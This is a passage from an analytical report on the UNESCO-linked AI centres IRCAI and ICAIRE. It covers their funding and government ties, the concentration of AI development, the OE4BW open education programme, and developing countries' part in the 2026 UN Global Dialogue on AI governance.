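IRCAI supplements its Slovenian funding with project money from other sources. In one headline, it announced "9 million funding from the EU" for RAIDO, a project on trustworthy and energy-efficient AI. EU research grants of that size usually go to a group of institutions, so IRCAI's share was probably much smaller.

IRCAI's best-known corporate partner is Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, with which it founded the Compute for Climate Fellowship in 2023. According to IRCAI's *Compute for Climate Fellowship 2026*, start-ups receive AWS credits to cover the computing costs of a prototype, along with guidance from experts at both organisations.

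AWS gave $1 million in credits in the first year and planned up to $1.5 million in the second, according to its *Funding the future*. The programme then grew to up to $4 million for 23 companies, according to *The Compute for Climate Fellowship's 2025 cohort is here* (AWS, 2025). For 2026, AWS offered up to $2 million for up to 10 start-ups, whose names were due on 4 December. The maximum total has halved in a year, but the amount per company has stayed at roughly $170,000 to $200,000 since 2024.

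These credits go to the start-ups, and there is no sign that AWS pays IRCAI itself, so the fellowship depends on AWS more than the centre does. A research centre in a small country could hardly afford advanced computing for dozens of companies, and the start-ups end up with prototypes they might not otherwise have built. Judged by whether it changes systems, this may be IRCAI's most productive programme, though it changes climate technology rather than how anyone governs AI.

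One drawback is that the credits pay for AWS's own services, so a start-up that builds its prototype there has a reason to stay as a paying customer. This makes the programme partly marketing for AWS, backed by IRCAI's scientific reputation and connection with UNESCO. AWS also decides how much to give, and the amount fell in 2026.

A conflict of interest is the more serious worry. In 2026 IRCAI hosted a symposium on governing AI infrastructure sustainably, and AWS, which operates large data centres, has a direct commercial interest in that subject. There is no evidence that the partnership has led IRCAI to soften anything it has said. The centre seems aware of the general risk, since it gave its proposed ethics group the job of overseeing all partnerships and funding bids and preventing "ethics washing". Publishing the group's assessment of the AWS partnership would be the best answer to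 critics.

### ICAIRE in Riyadh

ICAIRE is much closer to its government. Its board chairman, Abdullah Alghamdi, is also president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, the state body for AI. The authority and the centre together represented Saudi Arabia as co-host of the 2026 forum, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

This gave ICAIRE a part in diplomacy that IRCAI has not had. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) reports that the three issued a joint statement after a closed meeting of ministers, which Alghamdi and Regnér co-chaired. According to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), they reaffirmed the Recommendation and called for UNESCO to give states more help with national strategies.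 More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended the forum, but the statement was issued in the names of Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, so it shouldn't be read as a commitment by 60 governments. It is also a call for action, so it still counts as activity.

ICAIRE should find it easier to get its advice into Saudi policy because its chairman also runs the authority that would act on it. For the same reason, it is hard to imagine the centre publicly criticising Saudi Arabia's use of AI. ICAIRE's message during the forum was about the host's prestige, as reported in the headline of Hassan (2026), *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*. IRCAI has a milder version of this problem. No government authority runs it, but its funder, Slovenia, has also used it in diplomacy. During the country's EU presidency in 2021, IRCAI and the foreign ministry organised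 14 events on AI with Slovenian embassies and other missions in 12 countries.

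## How developing countries take part in AI and its governance

Jermol told *Italia Oggi* in 2025 that the richest countries dominate AI development, and that this could widen the gap between them and other countries. The figures mostly support his claim about dominance. Whether they support his concern about a widening gap depends on which gap he meant, because poorer countries are catching up in internet access but still have little part in building AI.

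### How concentrated AI development is

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in July 2026 that a handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced AI systems. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript, he put private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison.

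Latin America and the Caribbean produce 6.6% of the world's GDP but receive 1.12% of AI investment, according to the Caribbean AI Task Force's *Toward Harmonized AI Policies and Recommendations for the Caribbean* (2026). The region's share of investment is about a sixth of its share of GDP. The task force also cites a UN estimate that the United States and China together hold about 60% of AI patents.

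Whether a country builds leading AI models seems to depend on its size as well as its wealth, so "the richest countries" isn't quite the right description of those that do. China builds them despite being much poorer per person than Slovenia, and most rich countries don't.

People need internet access to use most AI tools. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet this year. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. Connections are also worse in low-income countries, where 5G networks cover 4% of the population, compared with 86% in high-income countries. In the least developed countries, a mobile data package typically costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the usual affordability target.

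The previous year's figures were 94% and 23%, according to Giga, a UN project that connects schools to the internet. The nine-point difference for low-income countries isn't a reliable measure of one year's growth, because ITU revises its old estimates as new data arrive and the World Bank's list of low-income countries changes. Still, ITU's overall finding is that digital divides are narrowing.

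The gap in building AI could grow anyway. Latin America and the Caribbean account for 14% of the world's visits to AI services but only about 8% of its population, so heavy use doesn't necessarily bring investment. The task force also cites a UN projection that the global AI market will grow about twenty-fivefold between 2023 and 2033. If every region kept its present share, the dollar gaps between them would grow by the same factor. In *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, Chen (2026) reports a related worry among delegates at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, that a fragmented world would concentrate advanced computing in rich economies. Given these risks, Jermol's use of "could" seems fair.

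### Using AI, building it and writing its rules

A country can take part in AI by using it, building it or helping to write its rules, but success in one doesn't guarantee success in the others. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) reports that AI monitoring of fisheries in Kiribati has helped the government recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing. Kanni Wignaraja, who heads the UN Development Programme (UNDP) in Asia and the Pacific, called results like this "real wins", but "within a system the Pacific did not design".

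The open educational resources and open technologies that Jermol favours help developing countries most with using AI. A teacher can take a free course on AI, translate it and teach it without asking permission. Pupils without an internet connection can use a printed or downloaded copy, though they still need a connection for most AI tools.

Open technologies also help people build AI. Anyone may use and change the code of open-source software, so a developer can adapt an existing system to a local language instead of starting from nothing. The developer still needs data in that language and computers to run the system.

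Free courses benefit rule-making more indirectly. They can train the officials who will later negotiate standards or draft laws, but they don't give those officials a vote or pay for their travel.

### Open Education for a Better World

Jermol's main practical work in this area is OE4BW, a mentoring programme he developed with Tanja Urbančič and Anja Polajnar after Ljubljana hosted a world congress on OER in 2017. They began with 14 project ideas from their own network, according to Open Education Global, an association that gave the programme an award in 2020. On the association's podcast, Jermol said that seeing such enthusiasm and friendship across cultures had been "a game changer" for him.

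An applicant proposes a free course, textbook or similar resource. The organisers consider how well it fits the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, its likely social impact, how developed the idea is and whether the applicant can finish it. A volunteer expert then advises the applicant online for six months, usually every week or two. The programme charges no fees and ends with a public presentation.

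In its first three years the programme produced 131 resources with 250 participants from 40 countries, according to *Open Education for a Better World*, its own entry for the New European Bauhaus Prizes, an EU award. The resources included booklets on midwifery for poorer countries and a literacy course for Yoruba people who don't speak English. Up to a hundred online learners tested some of the resources during development. Two-thirds of the programme's advisers came from the global South, so people from poorer regions had some say in how it ran.

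The 2025 round was larger. IRCAI's *Advancing Open Education* (2025) lists 92 projects, chosen from 125 applications, with 160 developers in 26 countries and 90 mentors. Only two of the 11 thematic groups dealt with AI, so OE4BW is still mainly an open education programme.

The programme's cumulative totals don't agree. Adding the 2025 round to IRCAI's earlier count should give more than 540 projects, but Westermann (2026), who has coordinated part of the programme, counts 420 after eight years, with 607 participants from 53 countries. The totals may differ because IRCAI counted every accepted project and Westermann counted only completed ones. Neither total is broken down by rich and poor countries.

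Evidence of the programme's effects is limited, and its founders helped to produce most of it. In *Open education for a better world* (2019), Urbančič, Polajnar and Jermol concluded after two rounds that their model was useful for building skills in open education. All three also co-wrote *UNESCO OE4BW Online Mentoring Programme* (Patil, Baviskar and colleagues, undated), a six-author survey of the opinions of 5 coordinators, 58 mentors, 63 developers and 148 learners. Surveys like this tend to miss people who dropped out, and satisfaction with a programme doesn't show that participants learned from it.

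To their credit, Patil and colleagues also listed what needed improvement, including funding, the choice of proposals, developers' accountability and follow-up once a project ends. Follow-up matters most here, because without it nobody knows whether a school ever used the materials. (The programme also appears in UNESCO's 2023 report on OER, as the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Open Education for a Better World Mentoring Programme in the UNESCO Report* points out. But that report summarises what 78 countries told UNESCO about their own work, so it isn't an outside evaluation.)

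The programme's future is also uncertain. Westermann says Jermol's Chair and Slovenia's national commission for UNESCO have done the most to sustain it, and he sees "serious questions" about how long it can last. It now belongs to IRCAI and so faces pressure to turn towards AI. In October 2026 Westermann led a conference session on finding it a strategy and a source of income.

### What African governments lacked in 2021

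A UNESCO survey from the year IRCAI launched gives some idea of the need for materials like these. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa*, Sibal and Neupane (2021) analysed answers from 32 countries. AI was a priority in the national development plans of 21 of them, and all 32 asked UNESCO for help building skills and institutions.

Nineteen countries lacked both materials for teaching AI and people to teach it. Free courses would have given them the materials but not the teachers. Another ten had materials but too few trained people. More materials alone would have done little for them, but a programme that also mentors people might have helped.

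OER could do less to address other shortages. Twenty-two countries had limited research facilities and too few researchers, and 16 had neither data for training AI systems nor the ability to create it. Twenty-six lacked the staff to deal with AI's ethical implications, which UNESCO would soon ask governments to do in its Recommendation. Only nine had taken any measures against algorithmic discrimination.

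These figures show what governments said they needed in 2021, before ChatGPT and the later wave of national AI strategies. Some of those gaps have probably narrowed since. For each country, Sibal and Neupane mostly relied on a single respondent, often in a technology ministry.

### The objection about computing power

Free materials do not provide computing power or bargaining power, so they do little to reduce the concentration that worries Jermol. A foreign company that rents out computing could raise the price or cut off the service. Open models reduce dependence on any one supplier, but they still need chips to run. Developers who trained on free courses might also emigrate.

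The usual reply is that most countries were never going to build leading models. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, Grigorian (2026) says these countries' governments have little money to spare for costly AI industrial policy. He sees more promise in creating conditions for businesses to use AI productively. The Caribbean task force also accepts that its region doesn't need to compete at the frontier, but it wants local companies to develop and export AI tools.

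The reply is convincing about the use of AI but less so about bargaining power. Trained officials can write better contracts, but a buyer with no alternative supplier still negotiates from a weak position.

Other organisations are trying to provide what OER can't. The African Development Bank and UNDP are starting to implement their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). UNDP has also partnered with the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and the partnership's stated priority is better access to computing power (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). Both announcements date from October 2026, so it is too early to judge either effort.

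### Who registered for IRCAI's launch

Participation in governance is harder to measure, and organisers often fall back on attendance. The 123 countries represented among registrations for IRCAI's 2021 launch sound thoroughly global, but the regional figures in IRCAI's event report give a different impression:

| Region | Registered | Share of 1,083 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and North America | 712 | 65.7% |
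| Africa | 134 | 12.4% |
| Asia-Pacific | 94 | 8.7% |
| Arab states | 73 | 6.7% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 70 | 6.5% |

Almost two-thirds of registrations came from Europe and North America. Africa was not badly under-represented. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 15% of the world's population in 2021, and a proportional share would have been about 160 registrations. (IRCAI counted the Arab states separately, so that group probably includes most of North Africa.) The Asia-Pacific region was much less well represented, with under 9% of registrations but more than half of the world's people. The timing may explain part of this, since the first day began at 14:30, which is evening in East Asia if the programme used Ljubljana time.

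The shares show who heard about the event and wanted to come, but not who attended, who spoke or whose advice IRCAI took. Africans were more prominent in the programme than their 12% share suggests, because speakers on the first day's panel about building a global AI community came largely from African groups such as Masakhane, which researches African languages. A single online launch also isn't a fair sample of IRCAI's work since then.

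### What Caribbean countries might keep, share or buy

Participants in a smaller workshop in Jamaica had to decide what a small state should control itself, what it should share with its neighbours and what it could safely buy abroad. The workshop was part of a digital policy school held at the University of the West Indies from 29 June to 2 July 2026, with support from an EU partnership whose AI work IRCAI leads. Polona Pičman Štefančič, from Slovenia's Ministry of the Interior and Public Administration, gave a lecture and ran the exercise.

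IRCAI's *From sovereignty to agency* (2026) proposes national control over critical and personal data, security, and decisions that affect people's rights. Under this proposal, neighbouring countries could share standards, experts, training and the testing of AI systems. Governments could buy cloud services, computing power and software abroad if the contracts let them audit the product, move their data and leave.

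This is a practical answer to the objection about bargaining power. A small island has little influence over a large cloud company by itself. Sharing one procurement standard with other islands gives it more, and a right to leave makes any threat to leave more credible. The plan still depends on the islands agreeing with one another and on a second supplier being available.

IRCAI calls the workshop's synthesis "independent", but Pičman Štefančič wrote it about her own workshop. The Caribbean task force, set up by the region's telecommunications ministers, had published an interim report in December 2025, and in its final report it argues that isolated national strategies won't work, so regional cooperation was not a European idea. The task force found that the Caribbean has fewer than ten companies built around AI, which helps explain why so much of the discussion was about buying AI.

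### From the Paris consultation to the Global Dialogue

UNESCO held a consultation in Paris on 17 April 2026 to help prepare the Global Dialogue. It covered AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safety and human rights. IRCAI (2026) reports that participants wanted developing countries to be properly included and shortages of computing power and skilled people to be addressed. They also favoured open models and data, with safeguards, and asked for working groups or other follow-up after the July meeting.

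Some of this resembles Jermol's views, but IRCAI's accounts of the Paris and Jamaica meetings don't name him. The Paris consultation discussed inclusion but was by invitation only, although people could join online and the organisers also invited written submissions.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs and nearly 4,000 people expected. Guterres told the meeting that every country now had a seat at the table. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, was more cautious. She said that effective participation takes "much more than just being here in a room" and that countries also need skills, infrastructure, money and institutions.

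The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, set out what that would involve. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) has seven priorities:

1. Countries should treat data used to train AI as a sovereign resource and share in the benefits of its use.
2. Developing countries need more finance for AI infrastructure, including through a global fund.
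3. Partnerships to build skills should expand, including those between developing countries.
4. Sharing knowledge and technology should be mandatory.
5. Open-source AI should let countries adapt systems to their own languages and avoid dependence on one supplier.
6. National rules should work together without being identical.
7. Developing countries should have a real part in setting standards and safety tests.

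The third and fifth are close to Jermol's position. The others, particularly mandatory technology transfer, go well beyond anything he has said in public. The first and fifth are also in some tension, because open-source AI works best when developers can share data freely, and a government that treats data as a sovereign resource may not let them. The South Centre doesn't explain how it would balance the two. Civil-society groups wanted a larger change. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) called for an approach to AI led by the global South.

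The Dialogue could not have granted most of this, since the General Assembly created it for discussion and the exchange of experience. Its most concrete results concern practical help. More than 20 countries have nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI skills, and UN agencies launched an expanded online directory of the help they offer. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, UNESCO's Mariya Gabriel said that the agencies had 623 initiatives for building AI capacity, only 87 of which involved more than one agency. A ministry looking for training may therefore have to deal with several agencies that don't work together.

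The Global Fund for AI that the South Centre wants was still a proposal. It would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Guterres promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for the fund and asked governments to back it. The Dialogue is due to meet again in New York in 2027.
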